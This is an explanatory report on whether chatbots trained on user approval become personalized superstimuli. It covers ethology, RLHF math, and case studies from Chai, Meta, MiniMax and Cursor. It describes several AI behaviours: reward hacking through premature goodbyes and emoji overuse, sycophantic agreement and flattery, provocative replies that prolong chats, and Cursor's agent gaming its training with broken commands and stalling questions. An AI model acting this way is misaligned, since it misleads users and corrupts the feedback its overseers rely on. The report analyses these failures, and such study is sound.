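# Generative AI trained on user approval as a source of personalized superstimuli

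## Superstimuli and training on approval

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behavior. Writers have since applied it to snack food, pornography and television, and more recently to generative AI, including chatbots, companion systems, and image and video generators. Developers can train these systems on users' reactions and tailor their output to one person. Whether this produces superstimuli depends on how animals and people respond to exaggeration and on what the training rewards.

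The Dutch zoologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973, ran the founding experiments on superstimuli. At the end of the 1930s, he found that birds preferred to brood eggs with exaggerated size, spots and color, according to the Nobel Prize website's page *Nikolaas Tinbergen*. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett describes birds that laid small, pale blue eggs speckled with gray but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster dummies with black polka dots. The dummies were so large that the birds kept sliding off and hopping back on, Barrett told the interview site Rorotoko. Geese, which roll stray eggs back to the nest, respond more strongly to a soccer ball than to an egg, according to a biology textbook from Macmillan.

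### Why a response can overshoot

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an animal's instinctive response to an object depends on only a few of the object's features, which he called sign stimuli. Much of his evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in the breeding season and fight off rivals. When Tinbergen put models into more than 20 occupied territories, males attacked crude models with a red belly much more intensely than even lifelike ones without red. They also courted a rough dummy with the swollen abdomen of an egg-carrying female, but took little notice of a real dead stickleback with a flat abdomen. A male that had never seen another stickleback reacted to the models in the same way, so it had not learned the response from other fish.

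The dead stickleback lacked the feature that mattered most, so that comparison doesn't quite show an artificial object beating a natural one. But if a response depends on one or two features, an experimenter can exaggerate those and leave out the rest of the animal. Features also add up, so more of one can make up for the lack of another. Male grayling butterflies rarely chased a white model female that glided past, and Tinbergen could improve the model equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter.

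Why should more than the natural amount of a feature work better than the natural amount? Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, proposed a simple mathematical answer. Describe each stimulus by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each receptor cell in the sense organ, giving how active the cell is. To get the overlap of two stimuli, multiply their numbers cell by cell and add up the products. Now suppose an animal has come, by evolution or by learning, to respond to one stimulus, s⁺, and not to another, s⁻. The model ranks any new stimulus s by the difference between its two overlaps:

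d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

The higher d is, the stronger the predicted response. The ringed plover, for example, lays brown-speckled eggs on sand or gravel. A simplified model with invented numbers gives its eye only two cells. The nest floor activates both cells equally, (0.5, 0.5). The real egg, with its pale ground and darker speckles, gives (0.7, 0.3), so its d is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. A dummy with black speckles on white gives (1, 0), so its d is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The model predicts a stronger response to the dummy because the rule distinguishes eggs from the nest floor, and the dummy differs from the floor more than any egg does. Real plovers did prefer such dummies to their own eggs in a 1937 experiment, though Ghirlanda and Enquist call their interpretation of it provisional because the experimenters tried no other dummies.

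The formula does not penalize a stimulus for being unlike a real egg. This does little harm in nature, since plovers do not come across black-and-white dummies. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in snail shells, gives two conditions under which such preferences can arise. Either the animal gains more from favoring slight exaggeration than it loses by occasionally overshooting, or the stimulus exploits a bias already present in the animal's senses. The most common pattern among the fish was a preference that kept increasing up to the most exaggerated shell replicas, whose features were three standard deviations above the population average.

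The animal evidence is deep. The ethologists Baerends and Drent spent twelve breeding seasons offering herring gulls pairs of dummy eggs, as Ruwet (1999), in *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, recounts. It also has limits that popular accounts tend to drop. Gulls consistently chose the lighter of two gray eggs, but did not reliably prefer a white one. In a review of the field, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, found large gains over the familiar stimulus mainly where a change adds intensity, as when a sound gets louder. Where a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as when a sound shifts in pitch, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus and rise little above it. (Whether praise behaves more like loudness or more like pitch is an open question, and a good deal hangs on it.)

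Some predicted superstimuli fail. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows and expected the parents to bring more food. The parents did not, and the males brought less. Classic examples also need careful reading. *Tinbergen revisited* points out that gull chicks, famous for pecking at the red patch on a parent's beak, pecked more at a black patch in the original data.

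### From animals to people

Barrett, who teaches at Harvard Medical School, made the fullest case for extending the idea to humans. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved on the savannah, and that people now manufacture their own superstimuli. Sugary drinks and French fries exaggerate the tastes that once marked scarce nutrients. Pornography triggers mating instincts, and stuffed animals with huge eyes trigger the response to infants. She also includes television, video games and war propaganda. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) adds that an animal that escapes the laboratory returns to natural stimuli, whereas people live among the artificial ones.

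Some of these products are so appealing because companies deliberately tuned them. According to *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, chocolate makers have adjusted their recipes to get the greatest effect from sugar and fat. A chocolate bar is therefore a mass-market superstimulus, which a company designs once and sells in the same form to everyone.

The evidence for humans is much weaker than for gulls. An ethologist can put the egg beside the dummy, change one feature and count the bird's responses. For people, the usual argument observes heavy consumption of something with exaggerated features and infers that the exaggeration caused it. Price, advertising and availability could also explain the consumption. Overeating may come from the way the body regulates appetite rather than from a preference for food sweeter than fruit.

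One of the few direct tests Barrett mentions, in the Rorotoko interview, let children choose between a teddy bear with adult features and one with babyish features. Children of six to eight were three times as likely to pick the babyish bear, but four-year-olds chose the adult-looking one almost two and a half times as often. Barrett's explanation is that small children gain nothing by attaching themselves to babies. That may be right, but the experiment only compared two toys, so it cannot show that a toy attracts children more than a real infant does. People, unlike plovers, can also learn what a product is doing to them and stop using it, and Barrett's own remedy relies on this ability.

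### What would make a chatbot a superstimulus

In March 2025 the education scholar Punya Mishra, in *Irresistible by Design*, called AI chatbots "a personalized supernormal stimulus". He argues that they offer endless patience, perfect attentiveness and unconditional regard, and that they adapt to each user's responses. This is an argument by analogy, without experimental support. The popularity of chatbots doesn't settle the question either, because hundreds of millions of people also use search engines and washing machines, which are not superstimuli.

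A chatbot is a worrying superstimulus, rather than just a product people like, if it meets two conditions. It must draw a stronger response than its natural counterpart, which is another person's company, attention or praise, and it must do so without providing the benefit that the response evolved to secure. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and gets sound advice has received the benefit they sought. The doubtful cases are exchanges that feel like friendship or esteem but lack the help in trouble, loyalty and honest view of where one stands that made those worth seeking.

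There are concrete reasons for suspicion on the second condition. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), a critique, describes chatbots as low-friction, always available, and able to mirror intimacy without becoming vulnerable. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), on chatbots and mental illness, notes that they tend to reverse their position too readily when a user challenges them and may fail to push back when a user crosses a social boundary. A friend's agreement is informative because the friend might have disagreed, so agreement that comes regardless carries very little information.

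The first condition is harder to establish. Tinbergen warned that an animal in a state of strong need, such as a captive bird kept alone, will respond to almost any dummy. Its enthusiasm is therefore better evidence of its need than of the dummy's appeal. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* cites research showing that people with smaller social networks are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Heavy use by lonely people could therefore mean that the chatbot is more appealing than human company, or only that they had no human company. Telling these apart requires comparing the chatbot with a person who is actually available.

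### How companies train a chatbot

A snack-food company finds its exaggerated recipe through tasting panels and sales. For a chatbot, the equivalent search happens during training, and the standard method has four steps.

In pre-training, developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue any kind of text, rude or flattering, true or false, and has no particular tendency to please. People then write or select good answers to sample requests, and developers fine-tune the model to produce similar answers. After this stage, it behaves like an assistant.

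The third step brings in approval. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the company trains a second network, the reward model, to give any response a score r. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, people should choose A half the time. When A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and when it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

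In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No human needs to read them, so the process can run through far more responses than any panel could judge. Companies usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

score = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

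Here x is the request, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the chatbot now gives that response, and π₀(y|x) the probability before this step. The number β sets the penalty for drifting from π₀. A smaller β or a longer run means more optimization pressure, which pushes the chatbot harder towards whatever scores well. Some variants skip the separate reward model. Current systems also get much of their training from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the training doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

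A reward model closely resembles the plover's response rule. It is fitted to a limited range of cases, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including responses unlike any that people compared. If people slightly preferred the warmer of two answers, the search may arrive at answers far warmer than either. Engineers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the quality it was meant to measure. But the search exploits the reward model's rule, not the user's, so a response can score very high and still leave the reader unmoved or annoyed. Training produces a superstimulus for people only if the exaggeration also works on them.

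The effect of training on people's reactions depends heavily on who supplies them. Paid raters mostly judge conversations in which they have no stake, and they follow written instructions, which can include checking facts and marking down flattery. Users judge their own conversations without instructions. They want something from the conversation, perhaps reassurance or company, and often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

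Users also produce two kinds of signal. An approval signal is a reaction that the company counts as success, such as a heart or a thumbs-up. OpenAI named thumbs-up data among the causes when it rolled back a flattering update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. An engagement signal measures use, such as the length of a conversation or retention (the share of users who come back after a set number of days). The two don't always rise together. A user may give a thumbs-up to a quick, correct answer and leave, or talk to a companion system for hours without approving of any reply. A company can act on either signal without reinforcement learning, by releasing two versions of a model and keeping the one that does better.

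### Liking, wanting and the claim

Psychologists make a related distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but not always. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food, yet their faces showed the usual signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Wanting can also occur without much liking, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer gives much enjoyment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applies this distinction to chatbot users.

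Tinbergen's experiments measured what animals did, so they are evidence about wanting, or something like it. No one knows whether the bird on the polka-dotted egg enjoyed it. A thumbs-up is closer to a report of liking. A return visit is closer to a sign of wanting, although people also return to tools they merely need. Training on approval may therefore exaggerate different features of an AI's responses than training on retention would.

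The claim that generative AI trained on user approval is a source of personalized superstimuli comes in three parts, and each can be true or false without settling the next:

1. Training on approval finds exaggerated social stimuli, such as more praise, agreement or attention than people give one another, and users respond to them more strongly than to the human originals.
2. Such training can fit these stimuli to individuals, so that one user gets admiration and another gets argument, according to what each responds to.
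3. The fitted stimuli are stronger than mass-market ones. Showing this takes a comparison between a version fitted to the person and the best version made for everyone, with the same people and the same measure of response.

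## How user reactions become a training signal

Few companies publish how they turn users' reactions into training data, but two accounts are detailed enough to show how those reactions changed a chatbot. Chai Research published one in 2023 about its companion app, and Meta published the other in 2025 about its general assistant, Meta AI. Chai counted it as a success when users kept talking, and its conversations grew longer. Meta AI began to end conversations too early when Meta used heart reactions as the measure of success.

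### Chai and the conversation that continues

On Chai's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open language model, and fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of its replies would have been slow and expensive, so they inferred which replies users found engaging from what the users did next.

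The simplest label for a reply is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply before the user left gets a 0. In Chai's tests, K = 2 did better, and raising K further didn't help. The label is crude, since users may leave for reasons unrelated to the reply. But these cases tend to average out over many conversations, and Chai had a dataset of 50 million replies, each with the preceding conversation.

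Irvine and colleagues then trained a small reward model to predict the label from a reply and the recent conversation. They left the chatbot unchanged. At each turn it generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, and N is a simple measure of optimization pressure. If the candidates are independent draws, the best of N ranks on average above a fraction N/(N + 1) of the chatbot's usual replies, as scored by the reward model. That is the 80th percentile for four candidates and the 94th for sixteen. Going from four to sixteen made conversations about 14% longer. Chai stayed with four because extra candidates required more computing power and each added second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

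The company tested this on live users, giving some the chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one. Irvine and colleagues report that, in tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70% longer and retention was more than 30% higher with the reward model. They trained reward models on 62,000 to 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of leveling off. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

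The paper's abstract attributes the higher retention to longer conversations, but the detailed results don't fit that explanation well. Chai's app has a button that regenerates a reply, so the researchers could also label a reply as a failure if the user pressed it. They compared the two labels over 30 days. Rewarding replies that kept users talking lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Rewarding replies that users did not regenerate lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Rewarding both lengthened conversations by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% may be chance. The difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that what keeps users talking is partly different from what brings them back.

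The percentages in these results are relative, so a 30% rise could mean that 13 users in 100 were still active on day 30 instead of 10. Half of the conversations on the app lasted ten messages or fewer, while about 1% ran past 500. Because very long conversations make an average unstable, the researchers averaged only over conversations of up to 100 messages. That makes statistical sense, but it excludes the conversations where one would first look for a superstimulus. The paper is also rough (a few sentences still have an X where a number should be), and the researchers counted messages and return visits without examining what the winning replies were like. Their results show that selecting replies based on users' behavior changes that behavior, but not that the selected replies exaggerated anything.

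### Meta and the heart

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues chose this signal after checking which reactions correlated with retention. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that hearted replies bring users back, because someone who already likes the assistant will both give hearts and return.

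Only about 0.1% of replies get hearts, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts, to give the reward model enough of them to learn from. The model estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation before it. When one reply got a heart and another didn't, the model scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

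The researchers then tested the reward model by having it score answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 (1 would be perfect) with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live use. Meta could therefore predict fairly well, before a release, whether a new version would get more hearts. But it had not directly trained any of those ten versions to get hearts, and the correlation might not hold once it did.

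For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama, Meta's family of language models. Training for all three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both from reward models trained on expert annotators' judgments. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. As at Chai, the chatbot wrote four replies and a reward model picked the best, but here the chosen replies were used for further training, so the effect could build up over roughly 10,000 steps. A penalty limited how far the chatbot drifted from its starting point.

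| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The changes are small in absolute terms. The published calculation uses a million prompts per version, with about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the middle version and 1,280 for the most heavily trained one. The confidence interval for the 9.7% rise is roughly 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may send dozens. The evidence for the 28% rise is much stronger.

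Helpfulness fell by 0.25 points. If the scores are on the usual scale, the preference formula from the previous section implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The rate of safety violations also rose, from 11.4% to 12.7%.

After training on hearts, replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. When a user thanked it, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores because people seldom put a heart on a refusal.

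People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model learned to exploit this pattern, a plain case of reward hacking. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version wished them a fantastic rest of the day and said bye, then did much the same after each further burst of gibberish. Another user, who had just said hello, was told that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

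The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. In the most heavily trained version, they came to about 2% of replies. If each drew hearts at twice the average rate, they would have added about 2% to the total, against an observed rise of 28%. Most of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone, or from closing remarks that didn't use the word. The exaggeration therefore raised users' approval as well as the reward model's scores, as the first part of the superstimulus claim requires. But the comparison was with a cooler chatbot, and nobody measured whether users responded more strongly to the warm version than to a kind person.

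### Why each signal distorts in its own way

A reward model trained on heart reactions scores a warm farewell highly. One trained on Chai's label, which is based on conversation length, scores the same message poorly because a goodbye is likely to be the last thing the user reads. Neither signal measures whether the user got what they came for.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared such signals using the same set of conversations with BlenderBot, a public research chatbot from Meta. For each turn, the chatbot generated 20 candidate replies, and a classifier trained on one signal chose one. When the signal was whether the user replied, the share of the chatbot's replies that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that were unfriendly rose from 9% to 12.5%. The researchers suggest that provoking people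 is one way to get them to respond. When the signal was a joyful user response of at least five words, the share of controversial replies fell from 17% to 8.5%.

Paid raters comparing replies side by side found those selected for getting an answer no better than the baseline, while those selected with the joy signal came out 9.5 points ahead. The joy signal also raised the share of replies that asked for information from 32.5% to 49%, perhaps because questions reliably get five words back. At Meta, where users could react with a heart instead of writing, questions became rarer. A language model counted the controversial and unfriendly replies, and it agreed with experts a little over 90% of the time. The rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is therefore weak evidence, but the gap between 24.5% and 8.5% controversial replies is large enough to take seriously.

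### Systems disclosed in 2026

The largest recent disclosure also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. Meta launched the characters widely in July 2024 and tested each of the next eight versions on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight raised engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much those users engaged, though Meta doesn't name the unit of engagement.

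Unlike the experiment with hearts, this system got its main reward from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. User reactions had a smaller role. To help pick example replies for training, the team predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but it did not use these predictions in reinforcement learning.

One reason was the failure of version 12. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated this version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. In live use, however, people used the characters about as regularly as before, and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The replies had become full of emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the reward model is probably rewarding quirks that people don't care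 about. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of superstimuli, because hard optimization had only made the characters tiresome. But engagement rose again after the team optimized less aggressively and adjusted its annotation guidelines and mix of training data. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

The chatbot also added emojis because it copied and amplified the style of the conversation so far. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that they could not affect the score, and the average number per reply still more than doubled in 120 training steps. Removing a feature from the reward signal is therefore not always enough to stop a chatbot from overusing it.

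Chai has continued to optimize its chatbots for engagement. According to a timeline on its website, it began using reinforcement learning in May 2023 to make chats less likely to end, and a month later it had a reward model trained on 100 million user signals. In November 2025 it started working with much larger models, with the stated goal of increasing "user revenue and screentime", and it credits the upgrade that followed in December with a 25% rise in both. The company does not explain how it arrived at these numbers, so they are better evidence of its goals than of its results.

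The same approach has spread to work tools, which use different feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. The signals include whether the user keeps the agent's edits and whether the next message expresses dissatisfaction. In a live test, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%.

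Cursor's agent also found loopholes. The company had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. That is plausible for code, where users can see whether the program runs, but much less so for companionship, where a user who enjoys being flattered has no comparable sign that something went wrong.

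### What each signal misses

Most users never press a feedback button, but the share who do varies a lot between products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that people using a chat tool for Google's programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of BlenderBot's users gave at least one such rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that the users who gave feedback selected themselves and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. About three quarters of their ratings in October and November 2024 were positive.

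Approval does not reliably identify good replies. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that when paid workers reviewed replies that BlenderBot's users had liked, they agreed with only 70% of the likes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback that users write in the conversation itself, such as "great job" or a complaint. Praise was rare, and some of it went to replies that complied with improper requests. In one of the paper's two datasets, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality on average than randomly chosen ones, because many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

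The timing of a thumbs-up also skews the training signal. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A reward model trained on this feedback then favors long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the feedback rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues liken this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth. A thumbs-up may also reflect the user's mood from several turns earlier. Romantic role-play and image requests draw different proportions of positive reactions, so a reward model can score a reply by its topic instead of its quality.

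Ratings carry little information when nearly all of them are positive. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Training a reward model to predict four-star ratings barely changed the length of conversations, while training it to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%. Complaints were more informative than praise, which may also be why Chai's retry label did so well on retention.

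MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, found that regenerating a reply is often not a clear sign of dissatisfaction. Its users do so mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get the moment exactly right. A user who regenerates a love scene five times may be enjoying it. MiniMax trains on these regeneration patterns and on how long people stay, and it found that session length predicted satisfaction better than the number of messages.

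| Signal | How often it appears | Delay | What it misses | What training on it encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | About 0.6% to 7% of replies | Seconds, though users often wait for the final answer | Most users, and errors that users can't spot | Long answers, flattery |
| Heart | About 0.1% of replies | Often comes at the end of a conversation | Factual accuracy, justified refusals | Cheerfulness, early goodbyes |
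| Continuing to talk | Every reply | Minutes | Why the user stayed or left | Longer conversations, and in one test more controversy |
| Retry | Every reply is either retried or not | Seconds | Users who just leave, and users who retry for pleasure | Better retention at Chai, with side effects unknown |
| Retention | Once per user | Days to weeks | Which reply made the difference | Companies use it mainly to choose between versions |

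Companies running social chatbots often want retention most, but it is the hardest of these signals to train on. A user who returns on day 30 may have read hundreds of replies, and the company can't tell from the data which of them influenced the return. Han and colleagues caution that signals this slow are much harder to predict than hearts. Companies therefore tend to train on a quicker signal and use retention or a similar measure to decide which version to keep. Choosing versions this way also optimizes for that measure, though more slowly, and it can favor a feature that nobody on the team has noticed.

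Short tests can understate a reward model's effect. At Chai, every reward model's advantage over the plain chatbot kept growing through the month, so a seven-day trial like those Meta ran on its characters would have measured only part of it. Long-time users also complicate testing. MiniMax found that people who had spent months with a character often disliked a change of model, even when the new one was better, because the character no longer sounded like itself.

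## Why training on approval increases flattery

At Meta, thumbs-up feedback rewarded flattery partly because people tend to press the button while exchanging pleasantries at the end of a conversation. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots also tend to become more sycophantic after training on paid raters' side-by-side comparisons. The standard method of training on people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that its reinforcement learning step can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit.

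Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in 2022 and found that larger models tended to show more of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that human raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for such preferences sometimes made replies less truthful. Ziegler and colleagues (2020) and Gao and colleagues (2022) had studied the broader problem of over-optimization, in which a chatbot keeps gaining reward while its replies get worse.

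Later work widened the definition of sycophancy beyond agreeing with false statements to include protecting the user's self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the ELEPHANT benchmark of 2025, which tests for this. The 11 models tested protected the user's self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, they agreed with whichever side the user took. Chatbots therefore exaggerate something people do for one another, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether users respond more strongly to the exaggerated version.

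### How a slight preference grows

Shapira and colleagues start with an idealized version of the reinforcement learning step. If the algorithm strikes the best possible balance between a high reward and the penalty for drifting, the new chatbot is a reweighted copy of the old one, which they call a tilted policy:

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

As before, x is the request, y a possible reply, r(x, y) its score from the reward model, and π₀(y|x) the old chatbot's probability of giving it. π_β(y|x) is the probability after training. β is the optimization pressure, and is the reciprocal of the β in the earlier formula, where a larger value meant less pressure. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

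One of the paper's sample users asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%, and that the reward model scores every agreeing reply 1 and every correction 0.5. Under the usual preference formula, a half-point gap means raters choose the agreeing reply about 62% of the time.

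With β = 2, the agreeing replies have a total weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and the corrections 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90. Agreement rises to 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%. Increasing the pressure to β = 6, with the raters' preference unchanged, raises it to about 90%.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, as Chai did, has a similar effect. If agreeing replies always outscore corrections, the user sees a correction only when every candidate is one. If each candidate has a 70% chance of being a correction, that happens 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time with four candidates, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%. With sixteen candidates, agreement exceeds 99%. This method uses only the ranking, so a tiny but consistent advantage is enough.

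Training can make the chatbot's agreement more extreme as well as more frequent. Suppose that 1% of the old chatbot's replies are gushing endorsements with a score of 2, while 29% are plain agreement and 70% are corrections, both scored as before. Training with β = 2 raises the share of gushing replies from 1% to about 12%, and β = 6 raises it to about 93%. Because a reply's weight grows exponentially with its score, hard optimization favors whatever the reward model scores highest, even if the old chatbot almost never said it. Training could therefore produce an exaggerated social stimulus that nobody designed.

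### When the effect vanishes or reverses

The same reasoning applies to any trait that a reply can have, such as praise, emojis or the goodbyes that drew hearts at Meta. Let g be a number that says how much of the trait a reply has. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, e^(β · r)) / Z

Across the old chatbot's replies, the covariance is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to get larger weights. Under weak pressure, the change is roughly β · Cov(g, r), so a trait becomes more common if replies with it score higher on average.

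For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the result becomes simpler:

change in agreement = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ is the share of the old chatbot's replies that agree with the user, p₀ is the share that correct the user, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(β · r) in those two groups. In the example with β = 2, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%.

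The formula shows when training has no effect on agreement. The change is zero if the two groups have the same average weight, and it is negative if corrections have the higher one. It is also close to zero if the old chatbot almost always or almost never agrees, because p₁ · p₀ is then tiny. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a chatbot confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. That holds under moderate pressure, but much less so under strong pressure:

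| Agreement before training | Score for agreeing | Score for correcting | After, β = 2 | After, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 54% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 3% | 17% |

More pressure can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose agreeing replies always score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. With β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because the average correction scores poorly. With β = 2, it falls to 13%, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh everything else. Likewise, a reward model that scores honest replies higher on average can still produce a model that flatters if a few flattering replies get exceptional scores.

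### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimization amplifies a gap that already exists in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to comparisons in which one reply agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of that preference. The log-odds are positive when P is above one half. Their measure of bias is the average log-odds over all pairs. If the reward model fits raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean score of agreeing replies minus the mean score of correcting replies.

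A majority preference for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that optimization will increase agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so foolish that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is slightly negative, so weak optimization would reduce agreement. Real reward models also fit preferences imperfectly, and the theorem for that case applies only if the bias exceeds a margin that depends on the error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the theorem guarantees a gap only when raters favor agreement by at least about 56% to 44%.

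The bias favors the user's view, whatever it is. Raters can reward one reply for agreeing with a conservative user and another for agreeing with a progressive one, so balancing the political views in the data doesn't remove the bias.

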